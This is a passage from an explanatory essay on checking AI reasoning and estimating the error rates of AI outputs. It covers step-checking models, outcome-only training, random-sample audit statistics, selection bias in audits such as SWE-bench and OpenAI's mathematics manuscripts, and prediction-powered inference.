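| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Completions and a stronger model's labels | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
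| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Prompting only | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the table understates what a checker can do today. It still shows how far general models have caught up with specialised ones. A general model can now give a usable answer when asked to find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution, and the model trained on human step labels ranks last of the seven.

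Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, ranks second without being given any step labels in training. The model reads a problem and a candidate solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it labeled the steps. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 60.3 to 85.2.

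Why would step checking improve when nobody rewards it? Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the model's written thoughts must reveal about which steps are correct. In words:

information about the steps ≥ (uncertainty about the outcome at first glance) − (uncertainty due to remaining errors in predicting the outcome) − (uncertainty about the outcome once every step's correctness is known)

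If a model learns to predict well whether an answer is right, and a glance at the solution isn't enough to tell, its thoughts must contain information about the outcome. If the outcome depends largely on whether the steps are correct, that information must be about the steps. The outcome does depend on the steps in most mathematics problems, but less so in the drug entry, where a wrong subtraction doesn't change the "yes", so training a checker this way would do little to make it detect the error. Fan and colleagues expected the method to work less well when steps and outcomes are loosely connected. On tasks where AI agents search, call tools and talk to users, it raised the share of first errors found only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

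*RefCritic* (2025) had already reached averages of 68 and 77 on ProcessBench with two models trained without step labels. During training, the smaller model's critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. Long reasoning before answering may be one reason o1-mini leads much newer models in the table. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step scorer without any human labels, using a language model's own judgments of where the first error is.

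DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, deals with proofs, which may have no final answer to compare. Its verifier reads a whole proof, lists the faults it finds and assigns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier trained only to match human scores could give a flawed proof the right low score while citing faults that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the listed faults were real, and included that judgment in the verifier's reward. This precaution is useful for auditing too, because a reviewer sent to step 7 wastes her time if the proof actually fails at step 12.

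Benchmarks with more varied errors are harder for checkers. *PRMBench* (2025), which contains 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, found that process reward models had only a partial ability to detect different types of error. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to open-ended mathematics problems. Human annotators judged 1,080 of the 1,860 steps (58%) correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. Errors tended to appear in the middle, after a few sound steps, so a reviewer who reads only the start of a solution would often overrate it.

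A checker that reads forward can also stop too late. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a wrong step may look plausible until a later step exposes its consequences. Their method checks whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step supports the next. If a step is supported but doesn't support the next one, the method splits that stretch into finer pieces and checks again. If the problem persists, it shortlists steps that might have caused it and compares them, partly by rewriting steps. The paper reports consistent improvements over other checkers on open-ended, medical and structured reasoning tasks.

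The second question helps when a checker misses errors. A perfect checker would not need it, because it would reject the first unsupported step. A mismatch also doesn't show which of two neighbouring steps is wrong, since a sound step can precede a bad one. Human reviewers can still use the same approach. When the drug reviewer finds that the 4 points in step 4 don't match the figures in the paper, she should look back for where the number came from before she marks step 4 as the error. To estimate an overall error rate from any of these checkers' verdicts, she has to correct for the mistakes they make.

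### Right answers that contain wrong steps

Mathematics solutions are hard to audit in bulk because natural language leaves room for dispute about each step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, avoided this problem by using artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about invented attributes. A rule might resemble "if Alice is a vertebrate and has fur, then she is a mammal", but with made-up words for the attributes. The puzzle then offers four statements, exactly one of which follows from the facts and rules. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such puzzles and rewarded it only for picking the right statement.

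For the audit, the trained model wrote four solutions to each of 500 new puzzles, and 1,768 of the 2,000 solutions picked the right statement. A program extracted every plain assertion from those 1,768, leaving out sentences with words like "suppose", and a theorem prover tested whether the puzzle's facts entailed each one. These solutions contained about 89,000 assertions, roughly 50 each, and 94.6% were entailed.

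That leaves about 4,800 assertions that were not, an average of 2.7 per correctly answered solution. The audit does not report how they were distributed, so a minority of messy solutions may contain most of them. It found that in 89.4% of the solutions the earlier assertions were enough to establish the final answer. The other 10.6% include some sound reasoning, because the test could not recognise valid arguments that worked by elimination or skipped steps.

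So with reward for the final answer alone, the model routinely reached right answers with some wrong steps, but it did not just guess and then write nonsense around the guess. A right answer therefore doesn't show that every line is right. A reviewer who finds a false line also can't conclude that the answer is wrong, and has to find out whether the answer depends on that line.

The length of the solutions probably explains part of the result. Wang and colleagues ran the same audit on a copy of the model they had trained on correct proofs. Its solutions averaged only 6.6 assertions, of which 98.2% were entailed, or about one unsupported assertion in every eight solutions. The model trained on outcomes wrote out much more of its search, and some of its false assertions may belong to approaches it later dropped.

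The 94.6% also comes from a looser test than a teacher would use to mark a proof. The theorem prover passed any assertion that followed logically from the full set of facts in the puzzle, even if it did not follow from the lines before it. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) applied a stricter test to reasoning written by people, checking whether each step followed from the particular facts and steps it cited. Of 1,305 steps, 82.4% did. These figures don't show that the small model reasons better than people do, because the tests differ. A human step fails the stricter test if its author forgot to cite an obvious premise or if the translation into formal logic lost something.

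The result also comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, in which every assertion has a definite status. It does not show how often right answers about drug trials contain wrong steps. Nor does it show that the written steps produced the answer, which is why Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, treat validity and faithfulness as separate things to measure.

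### How many steps need labels

Labeling steps is necessary only when final outcomes carry too little information about some of them. Emadi's *The Critical Horizon* examines when that happens. Suppose that a solution is either on track or off track after each step, and that each further step has a 10% chance of switching it, through a new mistake or a repair. With ten steps to go, an on-track solution ends well about 55% of the time and an off-track one about 45% of the time. With twenty steps to go, the figures are 50.6% and 49.4%. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of finished solutions, so final answers reveal very little about whether the early step was good.

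Emadi proves a general version. Take a solution of *H* steps, and let Δ² measure how different the solution's state is after a good and after a bad version of step *t*. Let η, a number below 1, be the largest share of such a difference that survives one further step. The difference that remains in the final outcome is then at most

η^(H−t) · Δ²

In the example above, η is (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64. The number of finished solutions needed to tell the good version from the bad one grows at least in proportion to the inverse of this quantity, so it grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end. Turning the formula around gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which *n* outcomes can still distinguish a good step from a bad one:

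H_crit ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 109 steps at η = 0.9 and 32 at η = 0.7. At η = 0.9, doubling the number of solutions extends the horizon by fewer than seven steps.

Running many completions from the same point doesn't solve this problem. If the outcomes of *W* completions have a correlation ρ with one another, they provide only as much information as W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 for a language model on grade-school problems, so even a very large number of completions provided only about as much information as two independent ones. This limit applies to judging whether a kind of step is good in general. For a particular half-written solution, separately sampled completions are independent, so running more of them gives a more precise estimate of the chance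 of success from that point.

The remedy is to add *checkpoints*, points partway through where someone checks the state of the solution. A step then only needs to have a detectable effect at the next checkpoint. If every step blurs the signal equally, *m* checkpoints work best when spaced evenly, so the longest gap in a solution of H steps is H/(m + 1), rounded up. For a solution of 200 steps with a horizon of 32, six checkpoints are enough because the longest gap is 29 steps, while five would leave a gap of 34. If some steps blur the signal more than others, each checkpoint should go as far past the previous one as the available data allow, which puts checkpoints closer together where more of the signal is lost. To keep the number of solutions needed manageable as solutions get longer, the number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to their length.

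A checkpoint in this sense tests the solution so far, for example whether an intermediate result is right, whereas a label judges one isolated step. For the drug reviewer, checking that the difference between the groups is 3 points would be a checkpoint, and it would cover the two figures and the subtraction together.

The proof is sound given its assumptions, but it is less clear how well those assumptions describe real models. Emadi's simulations match the predicted decay almost exactly, but they use artificial chains built to have a known η. His main tests on a language model cover the correlation between completions and the effect of averaging step scores. The calculation also treats η as the same for all mistakes at a given step, although some errors, such as misreading the question, may persist to the end every time.

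*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels. The number of solutions required is multiplied by at most a fixed power of the solution's length. Their method takes solutions with only a total reward, finds step rewards whose sums best fit the totals, and trains on these as if they were step labels.

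The guarantee depends on *bounded concentrability*. The solutions come from an old model, while the aim is to evaluate or train a new one. For every situation and every step a model might take in it, divide how often the new model would get there and take that step by how often the old model did. The largest of these ratios is the concentrability coefficient *C*. If the new model takes some step in 20% of its solutions and the old one did so in 2%, *C* is at least 10. It is bounded if it stays below a fixed limit. With *n* solutions, the error in estimating the new model's expected total reward is, up to a constant, at most

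H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

Long chains of reasoning can easily break this condition. Suppose the old model gets each step right 90% of the time and the new one 99% of the time. The new model completes 20 steps without a mistake about 7 times as often as the old one, and 100 steps about 14,000 times as often. *C* therefore grows exponentially with length, and the polynomial guarantee no longer gives a polynomial amount of data. Emadi makes this point about his own setting, and it explains why the two theorems don't contradict each other. The problem can be even worse in text, because the "situation" is everything written so far, and two solutions hardly ever share it word for word.

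The theorems also address different questions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assume that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, so an early mistake lowers the total by a fixed amount regardless of later steps. Their framework can cover a final answer marked right or wrong if the last step carries the whole reward, but then the earlier steps have no rewards to recover. Their method could correctly estimate how often a model succeeds without showing whether step 3 is correct. That may be enough for a developer who only wants more right answers, because mistakes that later steps nearly always repair have little effect on how often the model succeeds. An auditor, however, wants to know whether the step is true.

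She can roughly tell which case applies to a particular system. She takes a solution with a correct early step, makes a second version with a deliberate mistake in that step, and has the model finish each version many times. If the success rates differ clearly, outcomes are informative about that step. If they are nearly the same, a checker trained on outcomes will not learn to notice the mistake, and someone has to label the step or put a checkpoint soon after it. The subtraction in the drug example would give nearly the same rates, since "3 points" and "4 points" both lead to yes.

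## What a clean random sample says about the unchecked judgments

The drug reviewer has time to check only 10 of the 99 entries. Suppose a computer picks the 10 at random and she finds that all of them are correct. Assume for now that she never makes a mistake. The other 89 entries may still contain errors, but because the sample was random, she can calculate how many errors would make this result surprising.

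### The chance of missing every error

Call the number of judgments *n*, the number of wrong ones *f* and the number of checks *b*. The reviewer could draw C(n, b) different samples, where C(n, b) stands for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*. Of these samples, C(n − f, b) contain only correct judgments. A random draw gives every sample the same chance, so she misses all the errors with probability

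C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

When two entries are wrong, a shorter calculation gives the same number. The first wrong entry is among the 89 unchecked entries with probability 89/99. If it is, 88 of the remaining 98 entries are unchecked, so the second is unchecked too with probability 88/98. The product is 0.81, so ten checks would miss both errors about four times out of five.

The table gives the chance that the reviewer finds nothing wrong, for different numbers of errors and checks.

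| Wrong entries among the 99 | 10 checks | 30 checks | 66 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| 2 | 81% | 48% | 11% |
| 5 | 58% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 33% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A clean sample of ten is decent evidence against 20 wrong entries, but it hardly counts against one or two.

### How many errors a clean sample leaves room for

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a share *r* of the judgments is wrong, and the list is so long that drawing a few doesn't noticeably change that share. Then *b* checks all come out clean with probability (1 − r)^b. Statisticians usually treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting the probability equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives

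upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/b)

For ten checks the bound is 26%. If more than 26% of the entries were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. For larger *b* the bound is close to 3/b, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It gives 30% for ten checks, a little too high, and 3% for 100 checks, almost exact. The reviewer needs 29 clean checks to get the bound below 10%, 59 to get it below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

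A reviewer who always calculates her upper bound this way will set it below the true error rate in at most 5% of her audits. A bound of 26% doesn't mean that the error rate is probably near 26%. It also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 26%, because that chance depends on what the reviewer believed before the audit.

For a list of only 99 entries, she can calculate the limit exactly. Ten random checks would miss every wrong entry 5.3% of the time if 24 were wrong and 4.6% of the time if 25 were. With a 5% cutoff, a clean sample therefore means that up to 24 entries could still be wrong, all of them among the 89 she didn't read.

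Factory inspectors turn such calculations into rules, a practice called *acceptance sampling*. An inspector checks *b* items and accepts the shipment if at most *c* of them are defective. Suppose an inspector checks 30 judgments from a long list in which 5% are wrong. The list passes 21% of the time if she allows no errors and 55% of the time if she allows one. If 20% of the judgments are wrong, those chances fall to 0.1% and 1%. Allowing no errors would therefore mean rejecting most lists that are 95% right, which is wasteful if 95% is good enough.

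Dodge and Romig's tables also cover double sampling, in which a borderline first sample leads to a second one. This would help the drug reviewer if one of her ten entries were wrong. That error would raise the upper bound from 26% to 39%. If she then drew 20 more entries and found them all correct, the bound would fall to about 15%.

### A low error rate and no errors at all

Sampling is much better at showing that errors are rare than at showing that there are none. This limit matters less for a batch of bolts, where the buyer can accept a few bad ones, than for a proof, which fails if a single step is wrong.

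The lowest bound a reviewer can reach on the error rate depends mainly on the number of checks. If the AI had reviewed 9,900 papers instead of 99, ten clean checks would still give a bound of 26%. Pollsters rely on the same fact when they interview a thousand people to describe a country.

How well a reviewer can show that the output is free of errors depends on the share of it she checks. If one of n entries is wrong and she checks b of them at random, she misses the error with probability 1 − b/n, so she has to check 90% of the entries to have a 90% chance of catching it, however long the list is. If two of 99 entries are wrong, she has an 11% chance of missing both after checking 66. If two of 9,900 are wrong, she has a 99.8% chance of missing both after checking ten, and she has to check 6,600 to reduce that chance to 11%.

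The reviewer needs to know which of these she wants before she decides how many papers to read. A low error rate is enough for a lopsided majority vote, but other rules for combining judgments require more.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

The miss probability alone doesn't say how likely the output is to be free of errors. For that, Bańka and Chudziak use the *Predictive Value of Pass* (PVP), the probability that an output contains no errors, given that a partial audit found none. The reviewer has to start with a prior *p*, her probability before the audit that the output is free of errors. An output without errors always passes, and one with *f* errors passes with the miss probability, *q*. Bayes' rule then gives

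PVP = p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

Suppose the drug reviewer thinks it equally likely that the table has no errors and that it has two. After ten clean checks, the PVP is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.81), or 55%. A prior of 90% would rise to 92%, and a prior of 10% to 12%. After so few checks, her confidence that the table is flawless still depends mostly on her prior. Starting from 50%, she would need 66 clean checks to reach 90% and 76 to reach 95%.

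How high the PVP should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If accepting a reliable output gains *V* and accepting a flawed one loses *L*, accepting after a pass is worthwhile on average when the PVP is at least L / (V + L). If relying on a flawed drug review does nine times as much harm as relying on a sound one does good, the threshold is 90% and she again needs to check 66 papers.

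The formula also requires a guess about how many errors a flawed output has. If the alternative to a perfect table is one with 20 errors, ten clean checks raise the probability that the table is perfect from 50% to 92%, but only to 53% if the alternative has a single error. A reviewer who doesn't know how many errors to assume can average the miss probability over several possibilities. If a flawed table is equally likely to have 1, 2, 5 or 10 errors, the average miss probability is 65% and the PVP is 60%. Flawed tables that pass the audit also tend to have fewer errors than flawed tables in general. The share with ten errors falls from 25% before the audit to about 12% after it, and the share with one error rises from 25% to 34%.

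Bańka and Chudziak prove that adding true claims to an output lowers the PVP, or at least never raises it, if the number of errors and the number of checks stay the same. They write the miss probability as a product with one factor per check:

q = (n − f)/n × (n − f − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − f − b + 1)/(n − b + 1)

Each factor equals 1 minus *f* divided by the number of claims left to draw from. A longer output makes that fraction smaller and the factor larger, so *q* rises and the PVP falls. If the output has fewer than *b* correct claims, the audit is certain to include an error, so *q* is zero, a pass is conclusive, and adding claims can't raise the PVP any further.

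To show the size of the effect, they assembled documents from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims labeled by whether text and tables support them. Each flawed document contained two unsupported claims, and each audit checked five claims. As the documents grew from 10 claims to 80, the share of flawed ones that passed rose from 22% to 88% and the PVP fell from 82% to 53%. The share of all documents that passed rose from 61% to 94%, so a manager who looked only at the pass rate would have thought quality was improving. With five unsupported claims per flawed document, the PVP fell from 99.7% to 58%. A second collection, FEVER, gave nearly identical results for two unsupported claims.

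The results of these experiments were nearly certain in advance, because a computer drew the samples and the labels served as a perfect checker. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show how errors are distributed in documents that AI systems actually write. That distribution matters because longer documents probably contain more errors. When Bańka and Chudziak made 20% of the claims unsupported at every length, the PVP fell only from 82% to 76%. The dilution is worst for outputs that are nearly all correct, which the better AI systems are getting closer to producing.

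The auditor can even cause dilution herself by splitting claims more finely. If she counts "there was a trial" as a separate claim, she learns less about the document from five checks than she otherwise would. Finer splitting may let her make more checks, but she should compare audits by the share of the text they cover rather than by the number of claims.

Bańka and Chudziak suggest either increasing the number of checks as the output grows or limiting the output's length. They also give a shortcut formula for the number of checks, (n/f) · ln(1/q), where *q* is the miss probability the auditor will accept. It works only when she checks a small share of the claims. For the drug reviewer's target of 90%, the formula would give 109 checks for a list of 99.

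### When the checker misses errors

Now suppose that the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong entries she reads and never flags a correct one. A flawed table can pass because she draws no wrong entry or because she draws one and overlooks it. With two wrong entries among 99, ten checks include neither of them 80.7% of the time, exactly one 18.3% of the time and both 0.9% of the time. The table therefore passes with probability

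0.807 + 0.183 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0.2² ≈ 0.84

The PVP falls by only one point, from 55% to 54%. At ten checks, nearly all the risk comes from the 89 papers she never opened, so improving her accuracy would hardly help. Her mistakes matter more as she reads more papers, and reaching a PVP of 90% now takes 83 papers instead of 66. Even if she reads all 99, she overlooks both errors 4% of the time, so the PVP can't exceed 96%. The bound on the error rate rises from 26% to 26/0.8, or about 32%.

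This assumes that overlooking one error doesn't make her more likely to overlook the other. If both involve a statistical method that she doesn't know, she may catch both or neither. Reading everything would then leave a 20% chance of passing the flawed table, and the PVP would rise no higher than 83%. More reading wouldn't help, but a second reviewer who knows the method would.

False alarms, unlike missed errors, lead the reviewer to reject good work. If she wrongly flags 5% of correct entries, about 40% of perfect tables get at least one flag in ten checks. The PVP of a table without any flags stays at 54%, because false alarms remove flawed and flawless tables at almost the same rate. She can avoid most of the wrongful rejections by rechecking the entries she flagged, but this won't catch the errors she missed, because she never flagged them.

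### When errors come in groups

Whether correlated errors undermine sampling depends on how the auditor draws the sample. Suppose the AI misread the same statistical test in 20 of the 99 papers. If the reviewer draws ten entries at random from the whole list, she has a 9% chance of missing every wrong entry. The shared cause doesn't change that chance, which depends only on how many entries are wrong. Errors with a common cause can make a flawed table easier to catch, because such a table tends to have many of them.

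A clean random sample is weaker evidence when it is drawn in groups. Suppose the AI processed the papers in batches, and the reviewer picks two batches at random and reads five papers from each. If a fault affects either a whole batch or none of it, the first paper she reads from a batch shows whether that batch is faulty, and the other four add no information. Her ten clean checks then count as two, and the upper bound on the error rate is 78% instead of 26%.

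In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn existing mathematics competition problems into small programs, each of which generates new versions of its problem with answers. Expert auditors solved 220 of the resulting problems without seeing the code and accepted all of them. Eleven repeated the original problem, leaving 209 new ones. Zero errors in 209 independent draws gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate.

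However, the 209 problems came from only 149 programs. For 60 of the original problems, the auditors checked two versions that use the same answer program, so one bug could affect both. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report a bound that counts each program once, which gives the most cautious figure, 2.0%. If a bug affects only some of the versions a program generates, the second version provides some information, and the right number lies between the two bounds.

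The adjustment is small here because no program contributed more than two problems. If the auditors had checked 209 versions from ten programs, counting each program once would have given 26%, the same as for the drug reviewer's ten papers.

Cheng and colleagues also used their system to produce harder problems by changing the computation. On those, the first expert audit accepted only 1,733 of 2,299, or 75%. The same model wrote the programs for both tasks, and the perfect record on the easier one did not predict this lower rate. A sample is evidence about the list it was drawn from, so an AI's clean record on summarizing trials is weak evidence about how well it compares them.

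### When someone chose which items to check

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers use to test AI models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions.

If 82 of the 138 audited problems are faulty, then at least 82 of the full 500 are, which is 16%. The 59% rate among the audited problems can't be applied to the whole set, because the audit chose problems that models often fail, and tests that reject correct solutions make models fail. The other 362 problems could all be fine, or many could have other kinds of faults. For instance, tests that accept wrong solutions would be more common among problems that models usually pass, so an audit of failures is a poor way to find them.

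Auditing the most likely failures was still a sensible way to find faults quickly, but estimating the fault rate in the whole set also requires a random sample from the part left out. Suppose OpenAI had also checked 60 of the other 362 problems at random and found no fault. The upper bound on the fault rate for that part would have been about 5%, and weighting the two parts by size would have put the rate for all 500 between 16% and 20%. The drug reviewer can likewise read the papers that look most doubtful and then draw a few at random from the rest, as long as she keeps the two results separate until she weights them.

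### The proved part of 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. For some of the results, it also published formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the repository's figure that roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* counts by problem and gives 127 of 372, or 34%. The proofs alone don't justify trusting the remaining results, although the proved part can look like a large audit that found no errors.

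Whether that works depends on how OpenAI chose the results to formalize, and it has published no rule for this. OpenAI says in its release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it will add more formalizations "as we obtain them". That suggests a result joins the proved group once its formalization succeeds. If so, short proofs are probably overrepresented. *Studying proof data with proof theory* notes that longer proofs are more likely to break, so a collection of surviving proofs favours shorter ones, though this may not describe how OpenAI's collection came about.

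The more serious problem is that Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs, so a manuscript with a fatal error stays outside such a group unless someone repairs it. The perfect record of the proved results is therefore almost no evidence about the others, which may even be worse than the collection as a whole. Suppose that five of 100 results are wrong and that 42 of the correct ones have formal proofs. All five errors are then among the remaining 58, where the error rate is 8.6% instead of 5%. As with the programming problems, the selected group shows only that at least about 42% of the main results are right, provided that the formal statements match those in the manuscripts. It would help outsiders more to know how many formalizations OpenAI attempted and how many of those exposed a mistake.

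Coverage may also be uneven across fields. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his area of number theory, found seven of them relevant, and said that only one had a Lean proof. The article doesn't make clear whether he meant one of the 30 or one of the seven. One of 30 would be far below 42% and would show that the proved results are not spread evenly, but one of seven could easily be chance, since a random draw would produce one or fewer about 13% of the time.

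Errors that have already surfaced provide some evidence about the unproved part. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi writes that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation.

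Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, which is another minimum because nobody knows how many have been read closely. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes it to an internal audit at OpenAI, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

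thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now if mistakes were common. The argument has some force, and it gains more with every month in which few new errors appear. But readers choose manuscripts that interest them and that they can follow, and many run to over 100 pages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whom Infobae quotes in its November article, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

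The sign error also shows that counting manuscripts overstates how much independent evidence there is. OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families. A family can contain a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An auditor who checks a main result and two of its consequences has therefore made closer to one independent check than three. Counting families, as Cheng and colleagues counted programs, is safer, though even families may depend on one another.

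A formal proof can also verify the wrong statement. Lean confirms that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person or model has to translate the manuscript's claim into that statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 translations made and reviewed by people. A later audit by AI models found mistakes in 11 of them, or 22%. Machine translation isn't necessarily worse. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts judged 473 of 494 formalized items faithful to the source paper after manual correction, leaving 4% that were not. Neither rate applies to OpenAI's release, but both are high enough that someone should compare each formal statement with its manuscript.

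Labels can also overstate how much has been formally proved. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) went through 38 of OpenAI's families and counted 19 whose labels said that the main result had a formal proof. For two of these, a closer look showed that the Lean code covered only part of the family's claims. Comparing the Lean statements with the claims is a better use of a mathematician's time than rereading proofs that a computer has already checked, because the statements are a small fraction of the length of the proofs.

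A modest random audit of the results that lack formal proofs would give better evidence about them than the existing formal proofs do. Hindustan Times counts 245 such problems. If mathematicians drew 30 of these at random, refereed the solutions fully and found every one correct, at most about 21 of the 245 could plausibly be wrong. Refereeing 30 research results is a lot of work, but far less than refereeing all 245. Mathematicians would learn roughly how far to trust the collection, but anyone who wanted to build on a particular theorem would still have to check its proof.

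## Combining a model that checks everything with a person who checks a sample

A second AI model can easily check every judgment in a long output, but its error count is probably wrong because it misses some errors and flags some correct judgments. An estimate based on a random sample checked by a person is right on average but imprecise. A two-layer audit combines the two methods. The model checks every judgment, and the person rechecks a random subset without seeing the model's verdicts. The audit then uses their disagreements to correct the model's error count.

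Suppose the AI has now reviewed 5,000 papers on the drug. A model checker flags 400 of the 5,000 entries, or 8%, and the human reviewer has time to read 300 papers.

### Correcting for the checker's known error rates

Some of the 400 flags mark real errors and the others are false alarms. If a share *r* of the entries is wrong, then

flagged rate = detection rate × r + false alarm rate × (1 − r)

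and solving for *r* gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 4%, the true rate is (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04), or about 6%. That means about 303 wrong entries. The checker caught 212 of them and missed 91, and its other 188 flags were false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models that judge other models' answers and estimates the two rates from answers that people have also marked.

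When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 6% instead of 4%, the same 400 flags would imply that 3% of the entries are wrong, and at 8% they would imply no errors at all. Suppose the reviewer got the 4% by running the checker on 100 correct entries, of which it flagged four. A real rate anywhere from 1% to 10% could easily produce four flags by chance, so the corrected error rate could be anything from 10% down to an impossible negative number.

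The denominator, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, is the checker's *discrimination gap*. Accuracy is a poor substitute for it. A checker that never flags anything is correct on 94% of these entries, but its gap is zero and its verdicts contain no information.

The two rates can also differ from one list to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against reusing rates measured on one model's answers for another model without justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a small leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows different rates for different parts of a list, because a checker can be better on some parts than on others.

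### Correcting the total directly

The reviewer can avoid estimating either rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that makes no assumptions about the model. Write 1 for an entry marked wrong and 0 for one marked right. Then

estimate = model's average over all entries + average of (person's mark − model's mark) over the sample

Suppose the reviewer finds 18 of her 300 entries wrong, or 6%, and the model flagged 27 of the same 300, or 9%. The average difference is −3 points. The model flagged 8% of the whole list, so the estimate is 8% − 3% = 5%. This is lower than the reviewer's 6% because the model flagged a larger share of her sample than of the whole list, which suggests that her sample happened to contain a larger share of wrong entries.

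The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over all the random samples she could have drawn. The model's total is off by some fixed amount, and the differences in a random sample give an unbiased estimate of that amount. This holds even if the model flags entries by coin toss. However, the estimate is only as accurate as the person's marks. If she overlooks a kind of error, the estimate reflects what she would have found by reading all 5,000 papers and overlooking it throughout.

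A poor checker doesn't bias the estimate but does make it noisier. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance. If *F* is the model's flagged rate, *D* the share of entries on which model and person disagree, *m* the size of the person's sample and *n* the number of entries that only the model marked, the variance is

F(1 − F)/n + [D − (r − F)²]/m

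The first term is small when the model marks thousands of entries. The second is usually about D/m, whereas the person's sample alone has a variance of r(1 − r)/m. So when errors are rare, the method saves labels only if the model and the person disagree on fewer entries than are wrong. That condition becomes harder to meet as AI systems improve. If only 1% of the entries were wrong, a checker with a 4% false alarm rate would make the estimate noisier than one from the person's sample alone.

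*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = person's rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate over all entries − model's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives 5.5%. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also notes. The best weight depends on how closely the model's marks track the person's. With many model checks, using the best weight reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of marks.

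The table applies the formulas of Chen and colleagues to the drug example, with 300 human labels, 4,700 other entries and a true error rate of 6%. It gives the standard error in percentage points, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the AI's true error rate on such papers.

| Method | Checker with 70% detection and 4% false alarms | Checker with 90% detection and 1% false alarms |
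|---|---|---|
| Person's sample alone | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Error-rate correction | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.1 | 0.7 |

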